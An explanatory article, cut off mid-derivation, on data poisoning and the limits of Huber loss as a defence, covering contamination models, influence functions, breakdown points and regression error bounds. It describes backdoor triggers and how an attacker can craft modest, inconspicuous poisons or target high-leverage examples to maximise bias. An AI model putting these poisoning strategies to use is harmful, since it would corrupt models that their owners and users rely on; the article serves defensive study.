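# Robust loss functions as a defence against poisoned training data: Huber loss and its limits

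## Poisoned training data and what a loss function does

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It works because a model learns its behaviour from its data, and model builders rarely produce all of that data themselves. They gather it from web pages, customers, sensors and hired labellers.

One family of defences leaves the data unchanged and instead changes the loss function, the formula that scores how wrong a model is on an example. A robust loss function gives less weight than the usual formula to examples on which the model is very wrong. The best known is Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, which grows with the square of the error when the error is small but only linearly once it passes a threshold.

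Statisticians developed robust statistics to handle bad measurements and data that only roughly fit an assumed bell curve. Huber was not considering deliberate sabotage when he wrote in 1964. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, name poisoning as one of the newer reasons to study the field. Whether its methods work against poisoning depends on what the attacker can do, which varies considerably.

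### Training as a sum of losses

Take a training set of N examples. Each pairs an input xᵢ, say the floor area and age of a house, with a recorded output yᵢ, its sale price. The model turns the input into a prediction f(xᵢ, θ), where θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The residual is the gap between the two, rᵢ = f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ. Training is a search for the θ that makes the total loss small:

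L(θ) = ρ(r₁) + ρ(r₂) + … + ρ(r_N)

With ρ(r) = r²/2, this is least squares, the default method for regression (predicting a number). The factor of 1/2 only simplifies the algebra. Classification (predicting a category) uses the same kind of sum with other formulas in place of ρ.

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter: how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. To reduce the loss, training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, over and over, usually on a small batch of examples at a time. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the step in the standard way:

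θ_new = θ_old − (α / |B|) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ_old), summed over the examples i in the batch B

Here α is the step size and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. Because the total is a sum, every example contributes its own term, and one can think of that term as the pull of that example on the parameters. Training settles where the pulls cancel. For a linear model, f(x, θ) = θ·x, the pull of one example, up to its sign, is

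∇ℓᵢ = ρ′(rᵢ) · xᵢ

where ρ′ is the slope of the loss. Under squared loss ρ′(r) = r, so the pull grows in proportion to the residual and has no ceiling. The choice of loss governs only the first factor. The second is the input itself, and an example whose input lies far from the others (a leverage point) has a strong hold on the fit for that reason alone.

The missing ceiling is easy to see in the simplest model there is, one that predicts the same number m for everything. Least squares then gives the plain average. Suppose five honest values average 5 and an attacker adds a sixth value y:

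m = (25 + y) / 6

If y is 5, m stays at 5. If y is 35, m becomes 10, and if y is 605, m becomes 105. An attacker can make the average equal any number t by setting y = 6t − 25. When y is 35 and m is 10, the five honest values pull m down with a combined strength of 25, and the false value pulls it up with the same strength.

A range check stops this particular trick. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, a study of poisoned regression, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) scale every input and output to lie between 0 and 1 and hold the attacker to the same range. Replacing a share ε of the values can then move a plain average by at most ε. Because each false value has a limited effect, the attacker needs more of them, and the natural measure of the attacker's strength becomes ε, the share of the training set under the attacker's control, known as the contamination fraction.

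The poisoned share of the training data is usually small. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely considered more than 20%, since someone who attacks a crowdsourcing project, for example, can pose as only a limited number of participants. On web-scale data the share can be far smaller. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, cites work in which buying expired web domains would have given an outsider control of 0.01% of image collections such as LAION-400M, where that share amounts to 40,000 items.

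### What poisoners want

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. It lists only a few real incidents. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. Spammers sent Google's Gmail filter millions of emails to try to retrain it. Someone fed variants of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal malware service to try to make it misclassify the whole family. All of these systems kept learning from data that outsiders sent them.

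Jagielski and colleagues put the attacker's problem as one optimisation wrapped around another:

choose the poison D_p to maximise W(θ*), where θ* minimises L over the clean data together with D_p

The inner problem is ordinary training, which the victim carries out in good faith. The attacker solves the outer problem, and W is the attacker's score. Most poisoning terms describe different choices of W.

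In indiscriminate poisoning, W is the model's error on test inputs in general. NIST calls this "availability" poisoning because the aim is to make the model useless. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes such an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes, in which the attacker packs spam with words from legitimate mail and the retrained filter starts to reject legitimate mail.

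Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's output on a few chosen inputs while leaving the rest normal. One attack in the same survey changes how a speech recogniser transcribes a particular person saying a particular digit. The model's owner may not notice, because average accuracy hardly changes, whereas indiscriminate poisoning shows up in routine accuracy checks.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign has a small yellow sticker on it. NIST points out that this attack requires someone to poison the training set and someone to put the sticker on the sign later.

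### What poisoners can change

What an attacker can change in each example is separate from the attacker's goal, and it bears more directly on the loss function. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by which part of the example changes. A dishonest labeller can change only the outputs, which in classification is called label flipping. Other attackers can change only the inputs, as in NIST's example of malware detection, where anyone may submit a file but antivirus software assigns the label. The most capable attackers can write whole examples, and most backdoors work this way, pairing a trigger in the input with a false label.

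Input-only attacks overlap heavily with clean-label poison, meaning poisoned examples whose labels look correct to a human checker. NIST instead defines "clean-label" by whether the attacker controls the labels. The two definitions differ slightly because an attacker who controls the labels may still choose plausible ones.

Sosnin and colleagues express these distinctions as two limits on an attacker who can modify a limited number of examples. One limit sets how far the attacker can move each input, and the other how far they can move each output. Setting the output limit to zero leaves only clean-label attacks, and setting the input limit to zero leaves only label flipping. They also consider a second attacker, who can replace some examples with arbitrary ones.

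An attacker can combine any goal with any of these powers. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), for instance, the attacker can only flip labels and wants to change the prediction on one chosen test point. That attacker knows the victim's model family but not the loss function. The attacker in Sosnin and colleagues' work knows everything, including the parameter values at each training step. This difference in knowledge matters for a robust loss because an attacker who knows the threshold can try to keep every poisoned example below it.

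### Random and chosen corruption

A faulty sensor and a saboteur may spoil the same number of records and do very different amounts of damage. Imagine 10,000 examples of which 100 are bad, and a loss that limits each example's pull to some strength c. If every bad example pulls up or down by chance, the pulls mostly cancel, and what remains is typically about c times the square root of 100, or 10c. If someone has arranged for all of them to pull the same way, the total is 100c. The cap is identical in both cases. (Accidental errors need not cancel, of course: a sensor that always reads high behaves rather like a saboteur, though it does not look for the direction that hurts most.)

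*Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* (2022) grades the corruption of outputs by how much an adversary gets to choose. At the weakest level, both the corrupted examples and their false outputs are random. A stronger adversary chooses in advance which examples to corrupt, then studies the data and the true model before choosing the false outputs. The strongest adversary chooses both the examples and the false outputs with full knowledge of the data and the true model. Jagielski and colleagues wrote in 2018 that methods from robust statistics withstand noise but do poorly on adversarial poison.

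### Three models of contamination

Proofs about robustness need a precise account of what the attacker may do. The oldest is Huber's mixture, in which the training examples are independent draws from

(1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the honest distribution and Q is any distribution the attacker chooses. Each example comes from Q with probability ε and from P otherwise. In regression, each example is an input together with its output, so Q may contain strange inputs as well as strange outputs. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines the attack so that Q can depend on P and on the algorithm that will process the data, but not on the honest examples drawn. The attacker also can't remove any honest examples. Someone who seeds the web with fake pages before a data-collection run is in roughly this position.

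In Diakonikolas and Kane's definition of strong contamination, N honest examples are drawn, and the attacker inspects them all, removes up to εN, and puts arbitrary examples in their place. Such an attacker resembles an employee with write access to the finished dataset. The power to delete matters because an attacker could replace the only fifty sales from a flood plain with unremarkable sales from elsewhere, and no record left in the set would look wrong.

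In the third model, the corrupter changes only the outputs. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sets out several versions of it for the linear model y = x·β + z, where β holds the true parameters and z is ordinary noise. The versions differ in what the corrupter sees.

In the oblivious form, the corruption does not depend on the data. With probability ε, a draw from a fixed distribution Q, the same for every x, replaces the noise z or, in a variant, the whole output y. An example is a broken import script that scatters nonsense prices over a housing dataset regardless of the houses.

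In the adaptive form, the false output may depend on the input, so that

y given x follows (1 − ε) · N(x·β, σ²) + ε · Qₓ

where N(x·β, σ²) is the honest bell curve around the true prediction and Qₓ can be a different distribution for every x. A fraudster can now inflate the prices of large houses and deflate those of small ones, so that all the false records tilt the fitted line the same way. Even so, the risk of corruption is the same ε for every house, and the fraudster does not see the noise. A stronger version lifts both restrictions: the attacker sees all the inputs and all the noise, then rewrites any εN outputs.

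Strong contamination covers all of these attacks, with the minor exception that the number of bad examples in a mixture is random and equals εN only on average. Neither Huber's mixture nor the strongest output-only attack includes the other, because Huber's attacker can plant false inputs but cannot alter honest examples, whereas the output-only attacker can overwrite honest outputs but cannot change any inputs.

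None of the models includes the attacker's goal. A typical guarantee under them bounds how far the fitted parameters can drift from the true ones. This protects well against indiscriminate poisoning but less well against a targeted attack, which only needs to push one prediction across a threshold. A small drift may be enough for that.

Huber loss and similar losses limit only ρ′(r), the part of an example's pull that comes from its residual. Whether this limit defends against one of these corruptions depends largely on whether the poison needs a large residual to be effective.

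## How Huber loss limits the pull of one example

Written out, with δ as the threshold, Huber loss is

ρ(r) = r²/2 when |r| ≤ δ

ρ(r) = δ|r| − δ²/2 when |r| > δ

The term −δ²/2 makes the two pieces meet at |r| = δ, where both equal δ²/2. Both also have slope δ there, so the curve has no jump or corner. With δ = 2, a residual of 1 gives a loss of 0.5 under either function, while a residual of 90 gives 4,050 under squared loss and 178 under Huber loss.

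Statisticians write the slope ρ′ as ψ, and for Huber loss it is the residual clipped to the range from −δ to δ:

ψ(r) = ρ′(r) = max(−δ, min(δ, r))

In regression the clipping leaves the other factor of the pull, the input x, as it was.

Dividing ψ(r) by r gives an equivalent description, in which each example has a weight:

w(r) = min(1, δ/|r|)

An example inside the threshold has weight 1, as it would in least squares. With δ = 2, a residual of 4 has weight 1/2 and a residual of 200 has weight 1/100. The weight never reaches zero. Unlike Huber loss, redescending losses let the pull of a very large residual fall toward zero.

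The Huber estimate is an M-estimator, meaning an estimate found by minimising the sum of a chosen loss over the data. The M refers to maximum likelihood, which the method generalises (Fox and Weisberg, 2018, *Robust Regression in R*). The mean is the M-estimator for squared loss, and the median is the one for absolute loss, |r|. The Huber estimate lies between them. It approaches the median as δ shrinks to zero and the mean as δ grows without limit (Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov, 2025, *LARP*). For linear models, the total Huber loss is also convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. For this reason, *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) treats the computation as the easy part of the problem.

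### A worked example

Suppose the honest values are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the model is again a single number m that has to stand for all of them. Let δ be 2. It is easiest here to flip the sign of the residual and write it as x − m, so that a positive pull is an upward one. The Huber estimate is the m at which the pulls cancel:

ψ(x₁ − m) + … + ψ(x_N − m) = 0

At m = 10 the five pulls are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. They sum to zero, so the Huber estimate is 10, the same as the mean.

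An attacker now adds the value 100, which raises the mean to 25. Under Huber loss, the false value pulls m upward with a strength of 2, so m rises only to 10.5, where the honest pulls of −2 (clipped from −2.5), −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 add up to −2.

More poisons at 100 have these effects:

| Poisons at 100 | Mean | Median | Huber estimate (δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
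| 2 | 35.7 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 43.8 | 11.5 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 50 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 55 | anything from 12 to 100 | anything from 14 to 98 |

The Huber column rises by 0.5 for each of the first two poisons and faster after that, because the cap limits the pull of honest values too. When m rises by one unit, each honest value inside the threshold pulls down one unit harder, while the pull of any honest value past the threshold stays the same. While m moves from 10 to 11, four honest values are inside, so a poison's pull of 2 moves m by 2/4 = 0.5. Above 11, the value 9 has also reached its cap, which leaves three inside, so the third poison moves m by 2/3. The further m drifts, the fewer honest values can still pull harder against it.

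With five poisons, the honest values pull m down with their maximum total of 10 and the poisons pull it up with 10, so every m between 14 and 98 minimises the loss. A sixth poison moves the minimum to 98.3.

### The same damage from an ordinary-looking value

If the attacker had added 12.5 instead of 100, the Huber estimate would again be 10.5, because at m = 10.5 the value 12.5 has a residual of exactly 2 and a pull of exactly 2. A value half a unit above the largest honest one shifts the estimate as much as a value of 100 does.

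When the poisoned value is 12.5, the mean does slightly better than the Huber estimate, moving to 10.42. Under squared loss, the honest value 8 pulls the estimate back in proportion to its full residual, whereas Huber loss caps that pull. The cap greatly reduces the effect of a poisoned value of 100 but slightly increases the effect of 12.5.

A poison pulls at full strength if it sits at least δ above the final estimate. Two poisons at 12.5 fall slightly short of this and move the estimate to 10.83, while two at 13 move it to 11, the same as two at 100. Scaling up the dataset makes no difference. With 100 copies of each honest value and 100 poisons at 12.5, the estimate is still 10.5, and no single record would look odd to someone inspecting the data. The cap does nothing against many modest poisons like these, because none of them has a residual larger than δ.

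### Finding the estimate by reweighting

The weights suggest a way to compute the estimate. If one knew the right weights, the Huber estimate would be a weighted average, or in regression a weighted least-squares fit, which has an exact formula. But the weights depend on the residuals, and the residuals depend on the estimate. Fox and Weisberg describe the standard way round this circle, iteratively reweighted least squares:

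1. Start from some estimate, such as the least-squares fit.
2. Compute every residual, and from it every weight w(rᵢ).
3. Refit by least squares with those weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the refit, a linear model's parameters are θ = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy, where X has one row of inputs per example, y holds the outputs and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights.

With the one poison at 100, the procedure starts at the mean, 25. The honest values are all far from this estimate, so they also have low weights, between 0.12 for the value 8 and 0.15 for the value 12. The poison has a lower weight, 0.027, and the weighted average of the six values is 13.56. The weights of the honest values then rise, and the next rounds give estimates of 11.17, 10.62, 10.52 and 10.50. At the end, the value 8 has weight 0.8, the poison has weight 0.022 and the other four values have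 weight 1.

Because the problem is convex, the bad starting point adds only a few extra rounds. It matters more for redescending losses, where it can lead to a poor solution.

Fox and Weisberg also apply the method to a small real dataset, in which the prestige of 45 occupations depends on income and education. Two occupations, ministers and railroad conductors, fit the pattern badly. Least squares gives an income coefficient of 0.60 with all 45 occupations and 0.87 without those two. The Huber fit gives 0.70. It assigns ministers and conductors some of the smallest weights, but they still affect the fit, and the coefficient stays closer to the least-squares estimate that includes them than to the one that leaves them out.

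### Setting the threshold

Whether a threshold of 2 is large or small depends on how noisy the honest data are, so analysts write δ = kσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest noise and k is a tuning constant. The usual value, k = 1.345, gives the Huber estimate 95% efficiency when the noise is exactly normal, which means that the mean's variance is 95% of the Huber estimate's. On such clean data, the Huber estimate needs about 105 observations to be as precise as the mean is with 100. This value of k is chosen to limit the loss of precision on clean data and doesn't depend on how much poison the analyst expects.

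The analyst also needs σ, and has to estimate it from data that may contain poison. The ordinary standard deviation is a bad choice, because outliers inflate it. Fox and Weisberg give a common alternative:

σ̂ = (median of |rᵢ|) / 0.6745

In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745σ of the centre, so dividing the median absolute residual by 0.6745 gives an estimate of σ.

The five honest values in the example have a median absolute residual of 1, so σ̂ = 1.48 and the usual rule gives δ = 1.345 × 1.48 = 1.99, which matches the threshold of 2. After the attacker adds 100, the median absolute residual rises to 1.5 and δ to 2.99. This slightly looser cap moves the estimate to 10.6 instead of 10.5. With the ordinary standard deviation of the six values, which is 36.8, δ would have been about 49 and the estimate 19.9. Much of the protection in practice comes from estimating the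 scale with the median absolute residual instead of the standard deviation.

Software estimates the scale σ in different ways. SAS's *The ROBUSTREG Procedure* recomputes the median-based σ̂ in each round of reweighting. In Python, scikit-learn's *HuberRegressor* fits σ together with the model's parameters and uses a default k of 1.35. Collins's *Robustness comparisons of some classes of location parameter estimators* compares three ways of estimating the scale when the contamination may be one-sided. For small to moderate contamination of normal data, weighted averages of the sorted values generally did better than Huber-type estimates under all three.

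### The influence function

Two measures from robust statistics make the worked example general. The influence function describes the effect of a tiny amount of bad data at one point. Let T(F) be the estimate one would get from an unlimited supply of data with distribution F. Mix in a small share t of data that all have the value x, and see how fast the estimate moves:

IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

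Δₓ is the distribution with all its mass at x. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, a set of lectures, derives the result for M-estimators:

IF(x) = ψ(x − T(F)) / E[ψ′(x′ − T(F))]

The numerator is the pull of the bad point. In the denominator, x′ is a random draw from F and E is the average over such draws. For Huber loss, ψ′ is 1 inside the threshold and 0 outside, so the denominator is the share of honest values inside the threshold, whose pull still changes as the estimate moves. This share also set the step sizes in the worked example.

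For the mean, the influence of a point is x minus the mean, which has no limit. For the median, it is +1/(2f) or −1/(2f), depending on the side, where f is the height of the density at the median. On standard normal data this is ±1.25, however far away the point is. For the Huber estimate with k = 1.345, about 82% of clean values from the same distribution lie inside the threshold, so the influence rises as x/0.82 and stops at 1.345/0.82 = 1.64.

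Multiplying the largest influence by the contamination fraction ε gives a quick estimate of the worst shift. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.125σ for the median and 0.164σ for the Huber estimate, a little below the exact figures of 0.14σ and 0.18σ. Loh reproduces a rule of thumb from the standard textbook on the subject that this extrapolation tends to be accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to about half of it.

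Frank Hampel, who developed this approach in his 1968 doctoral thesis, also used it to justify the shape of Huber's ψ. Among M-estimators of the centre of a normal distribution that keep the influence of any one point within a given bound, the Huber estimate has the smallest variance on clean data. A lower bound requires a smaller k and increases this variance. The lowest possible bound gives the median. This result does not depend on where the bad data lie, so it is a better argument for using Huber loss against poisoned data than the more famous theorem below.

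### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of n values it is 1/n, because one bad value is enough, and this tends to zero as n grows. For the median it is 1/2. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) proves that it is also 1/2 for the Huber estimate and for every other symmetric loss whose derivative ψ is bounded and never decreases.

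As the worked example shows, each value, honest or poisoned, can pull on the estimate m with a strength of at most δ. While honest values are in the majority, there is always some m at which their pull balances that of the poisoned values. This is no longer guaranteed once the two groups are equal in number. The median-based σ̂ also remains reliable until about half the data are bad, so it does not undermine this result.

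No reasonable estimate of a centre can have a breakdown point above 1/2, because beyond that nothing distinguishes the honest data from the rest. But a breakdown point of 1/2 is a weak guarantee. In the example, four poisoned values out of nine drive the estimate to 12.5, above every honest value, yet by this definition the estimate has not broken down. Attackers rarely want to push an estimate to infinity, because someone would notice.

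### Huber's theorem of 1964

Huber's original paper gives a precise sense in which his loss is the best possible. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (Donoho and Montanari, 2015) describes it as a game in which a statistician chooses an estimator by choosing ψ, and Nature then chooses the distribution of the errors. The statistician's penalty is the variance of the estimate.

The rules of the game are strict. Each observation is the true centre plus an error, and the errors follow Huber's mixture:

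F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH

where Φ is the normal distribution with σ = 1, the statistician knows ε, and nature may pick any H that is symmetric about zero. As the number of observations n grows, the estimate's variance multiplied by n approaches

V(ψ, F) = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²

with both averages taken over F. For the mean, ψ(x) = x, and V is simply the variance of F, namely (1 − ε) + ε·E_H[x²]. Nature can make this as large as it likes. With one error in ten at +10 or −10 in equal numbers, V is already 10.9, against 1 for clean data.

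The theorem is that, among M-estimators, the one with Huber's ψ minimises the largest V that nature can cause, provided that k solves

2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k = 1/(1 − ε)

where Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below k and φ(k) is the height of its density there. Loh states the equation for a wider class of honest distributions, and this is the normal case. Solving it gives k = 1.95 for ε = 0.01, k = 1.40 for ε = 0.05 and k = 1.14 for ε = 0.10. Read backwards, the usual 1.345 is the best choice when about 5.8% of the data are bad.

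At ε = 0.1, the largest possible V is 1.49, which occurs when all of H lies beyond the threshold. Each bad value there adds k², the most it can, to the average of ψ² and nothing to the average of ψ′, so moving it further out doesn't change V.

The shape of Huber loss comes from the distribution whose centre is hardest to estimate among those under consideration. The density of that distribution follows the normal curve between −k and k and falls off exponentially outside. Its maximum-likelihood estimate minimises the negative logarithm of the density, which is Huber loss, quadratic in the middle and linear in the tails.

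### Why poisoners play a different game

Requiring H to be symmetric removes the attacker's main means of attack, because symmetric contamination can't move the centre. Adding 100 and 0 to the five honest values raises the mean to 21.4, but the Huber estimate stays at 10 because the two clipped pulls, +2 and −2, cancel. Symmetric bad data still make the estimate vary more from one dataset to another, but more data reduces this noise.

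A poisoner puts all the bad data on one side, which shifts the estimate. Collecting more data does not remove this shift, called bias, as long as the poisoned share stays the same. Huber's minimax variance theorem does not cover this case.

Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, tested how often the usual 95% confidence interval around a Huber estimate with k = 1.345 contains the true centre when some of the data are contaminated. For each setting they generated 10,000 samples, with most values drawn from a normal distribution and a share ε placed exactly at 4.0. With ε = 0.1, the interval contained the true centre 91% of the time for samples of 20, 84% for samples of 50, 67% for samples of 100 and 39% for samples of 200. With ε = 0.2 and samples of 200, it never did. Larger samples gave shorter intervals that were no closer to the true centre, so an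 analyst with more data would be more confident in a wrong estimate.

The same paper gives an equation for the worst bias of an M-estimate under contamination of any shape. For the Huber estimate, the worst case is a poison far out on one side, and the shift b satisfies

(1 − ε) · E[ψ(Z + b)] = ε · k

where Z is standard normal. The left side is the resistance of the honest data when the estimate is off by b, and the right side is the total pull of the poison. For ε = 0.1 and k = 1.345 the solution is b = 0.18, in units of σ. Under squared loss a tenth of the data at 4.0 would have shifted the mean by 0.4, and a tenth at 400 would have shifted it by 40, so the cap does help a good deal against crude poison.

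As in the small example, a poisoned value pulls at full strength once it lies k above the shifted estimate, which here means at 0.18 + 1.345 = 1.53. About 6% of honest values lie at least that far above the centre, so a poisoner can do the maximum possible damage to the Huber estimate without using extreme values.

### The median and the least possible bias

If bias is the worry, there is a better estimate. Huber's 1964 paper also showed that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any estimate that moves along with the data (add 5 to every value and the estimate goes up by 5). The worst contamination puts all the bad data on one side, say above. The median is then the point b with half of all the data below it, and only honest data are below it, so

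(1 − ε) · Φ(b) = 1/2, which gives b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability function. At ε = 0.1 this is Φ⁻¹(0.556) = 0.14. The Huber estimate's 0.18 is about 30% worse. With k lowered to 1.14, the variance theorem's own choice for this ε, the worst bias is still 0.17.

Loh gives a short proof that no estimate can guarantee an error below 0.14, and the proof also suggests how a clever poisoner would work. The poisoner starts with honest data centred at 0 and adds poison only above 0.14, just enough to make the right half of the distribution a mirror image of the left. This takes exactly a tenth of the data and makes the distribution symmetric about 0.14. Adding the poison below −0.14 instead makes it symmetric about −0.14. The two datasets are identical except for a shift of 0.28, so any estimate that shifts with the data must give answers 0.28 apart. The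 truth is 0 in both cases, so at least one answer is wrong by 0.14 or more.

The median is noisier than the Huber estimate. On clean normal data, Fox and Weisberg put the median's standard deviation about a quarter above the mean's, while the Huber estimate's is less than 3% above it when k = 1.345. On a small sample, the median's extra noise may matter more than its smaller bias.

Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, handled this trade-off by judging estimates on mean squared error, which combines bias and variance. In that model the asymmetry of the contamination shrinks as the sample grows. This keeps the two kinds of error comparable, but it does not fit an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data. Fraiman and colleagues kept the share fixed and, assuming a known σ, looked for the threshold k that gives the shortest confidence interval with guaranteed 95% coverage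 against contamination of any shape. For ε = 0.1, the best k was 0.79 with 20 observations, 0.53 with 100 and 0.34 with 500. A larger sample reduces noise but not bias, so the best estimate moves towards the median.

These thresholds are much tighter than the ones people use. The usual choice, k = 1.345, is too loose for estimating a centre on a large training set where an attacker may have chosen the bad data. Scikit-learn accepts no value below 1, though the comparison is rough because its fitted scale is not quite the same as a known σ.

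The results so far assume Huber's mixture, but the median also works under strong contamination. Loh shows that, in that setting, every estimate of the centre of a normal distribution has a worst-case error of at least a constant times ε + 1/√n, and that the median achieves this rate. For small ε, the median's worst bias under Huber's mixture is close to 1.25ε. An outsider who controls 0.01% of a web-scale dataset, as in the expired-domains case, could therefore shift the median of a normally distributed quantity by about one eight-thousandth of a standard deviation.

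## Guarantees when only the outputs are corrupted

For a model that predicts the same number for every input, Huber loss limits the damage from a small share ε of bad data to a small multiple of ε. Linear regression has a similar guarantee if every input is genuine and the attacker can change only the recorded outputs, as a dishonest labeller can.

We again use the linear model y = x·β + z, now with d inputs per example. For the numbers below, we assume the inputs are independent standard normal and the noise z is normal with standard deviation σ.

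### Why the shift stays small

At the true parameters β, a clean example's residual is just its noise, so the gradients of the clean examples point in random directions and mostly cancel. Their average over N examples has length at most about δ√(d/N), which shrinks as N grows.

A bad example pulls with a strength of at most δ times the length of its input, no matter how wrong its output is. An input with d entries has a length of about √d, but the combined pull is smaller than the sum of these lengths suggests, because the inputs of the bad examples point in different directions and the attacker controls only the sign and strength of each pull. Along any single direction, a bad example pulls with at most δ times the size of its input in that direction. That size averages 0.8, so when N is much larger than d, a share ε of bad outputs adds at most about 0.8εδ to the average pull.

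The honest examples resist as they did in the one-number model, where only those inside the threshold pull harder as the fit moves. If the fit moves a distance b away from β, and s is the share of honest residuals inside the threshold, the average resistance is about (1 − ε)·s·b. The fit settles where the two forces balance:

b ≈ 0.8·ε·δ / ((1 − ε)·s)

With ε = 0.1 and the usual δ = 1.345σ, s is 0.82 and the shift is about 0.15σ.

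d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, state the general rule behind this argument. Suppose the gradient of the average loss at β has length G, and the loss has a curvature of at least κ everywhere within a distance R of β. If G is less than Rκ/2, the fit lies within 2G/κ of β. The distance R matters because Huber loss is straight, with no curvature at all, once the residuals pass the threshold.

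### The error rate

Chinot (2019), in *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems*, turns this into a theorem. With high probability, the distance between the Huber fit and β is at most

C · (δ/s) · max(√(d/N), ε)

where C is a constant and s is, roughly, the same share as before. The first term is the error that clean data would give anyway. The second comes from the poison, and more data doesn't reduce it.

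Poison therefore makes little difference until the number of bad outputs exceeds about √(dN). With 100 inputs and a million examples, that is 10,000 bad outputs, or 1% of the data. Beyond that point the error grows in proportion to ε, the share of bad outputs. Chinot found the same growth in simulations with 1,000 examples, 50 inputs and false outputs of up to 100,000, even when the noise in the clean outputs followed a Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that it has no mean. The theorem also covers other convex losses with a capped slope, such as absolute loss.

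The distance in the theorem equals the typical prediction error on new inputs that resemble the training inputs. The error on a single prediction can be much larger, because an attacker can shift the parameters in the direction of one chosen input. A shift of size b then moves the prediction there by b times the input's length. An input with 100 features typically has length about 10, so a parameter shift of 0.15σ moves that prediction by about 1.5σ.

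### Assumptions that an attacker could break

Chinot's proof assumes that the inputs of the poisoned examples are a random sample, like the other inputs. An attacker who reads the dataset first can do more damage, without changing any input, by rewriting the outputs of the examples whose inputs have the largest norm. With one input variable and ε = 0.1, rewriting a random tenth of the outputs shifts the slope by 0.15σ, while rewriting the tenth with the largest inputs shifts it by 0.63σ. Those examples have the most influence on the fit, and left clean they would have done the most to limit the shift.

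For Gaussian inputs, letting the attacker choose which examples to corrupt increases the ε term of the error bound by only a slowly growing factor. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* gives a term of order ε√log(1/ε), even if the attacker can also change the inputs, as long as a filter first removes the most unusual ones. Without a filter, the guarantee fails if the attacker changes the inputs.

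The corrupted outputs must also be a minority. Chinot's theorem allows up to half in principle, but it requires a good share of the clean noise to lie well inside the threshold δ, which in effect keeps the corrupted fraction ε below some smaller constant. A smaller threshold limits the influence of each corrupted output more tightly, but it also leaves fewer clean examples to counteract the corrupted ones. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* therefore sets δ according to the noise, so that few clean errors exceed δ/2. Heavier-tailed noise needs a larger δ and gives a larger estimation error.

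Finally, Chinot assumes that the honest noise is symmetric and independent of the inputs. Honest data can violate this, for example if prices are noisier for large houses than for small ones. *Precise Asymptotics for Dense High-Dimensional Huber Regression under Heteroscedasticity* (2026) studies this case when the number of parameters is large. In that setting, the Huber estimate settles around a mixture of β and the direction in which the size of the noise varies.

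### Why no method removes the ε term

As in Loh's proof for a single centre, an attacker who sees the data can make datasets from two different parameter vectors, β and β′, look the same. At any input x, the honest outputs form a bell curve around x·β if the true vector is β and around x·β′ if it is β′, and the two curves overlap. If the true vector is β, the attacker changes some of the outputs that are more typical of β to values typical of β′, until the outputs at x are an even mixture of the two curves. If it is β′, the attacker does the reverse and produces the same mixture.

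If β and β′ lie a distance Dσ apart, the attacker has to rewrite a share (1/π)·arctan(D/2) of the outputs to make them indistinguishable. A budget of 10% allows D = 0.65. Any estimate is then off by at least 0.32σ for one of the two true values, however large the dataset. For small ε, this error is proportional to ε. Chinot uses a similar argument to show that the ε term in the theorem is the best possible.

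To make data from β and β′ indistinguishable, the attacker must choose which examples to rewrite, because most of the rewriting falls on long inputs, where x·β and x·β′ are far apart. This attack is impossible in the weaker adaptive model, where every example has the same risk ε of corruption, whatever its input. An analyst with unlimited data could look only at very long inputs, where a share 1 − ε of the outputs would still cluster around the true prediction. Huber regression pools all the examples instead, so it remains biased.

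### Corruption fixed without sight of the data

If the corruption doesn't depend on the inputs, Huber regression can recover β even when most of the outputs are bad. Suppose the broken import script adds arbitrary amounts to most of the prices in the housing dataset, and the analyst measures floor area relative to the average. Adding a given amount to the price of a large house pulls the coefficient for floor area up, while adding the same amount to the price of a small house pulls it down. Because the errors don't depend on the houses, these pulls tend to cancel, as they do with ordinary noise.

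d'Orsi and colleagues prove this for Gaussian inputs and corruptions fixed before anyone draws the inputs. A share 1 − ε of the outputs has only small noise, and the rest can be anything. The squared distance between the Huber fit and β is then at most of order

d / ((1 − ε)² · N)

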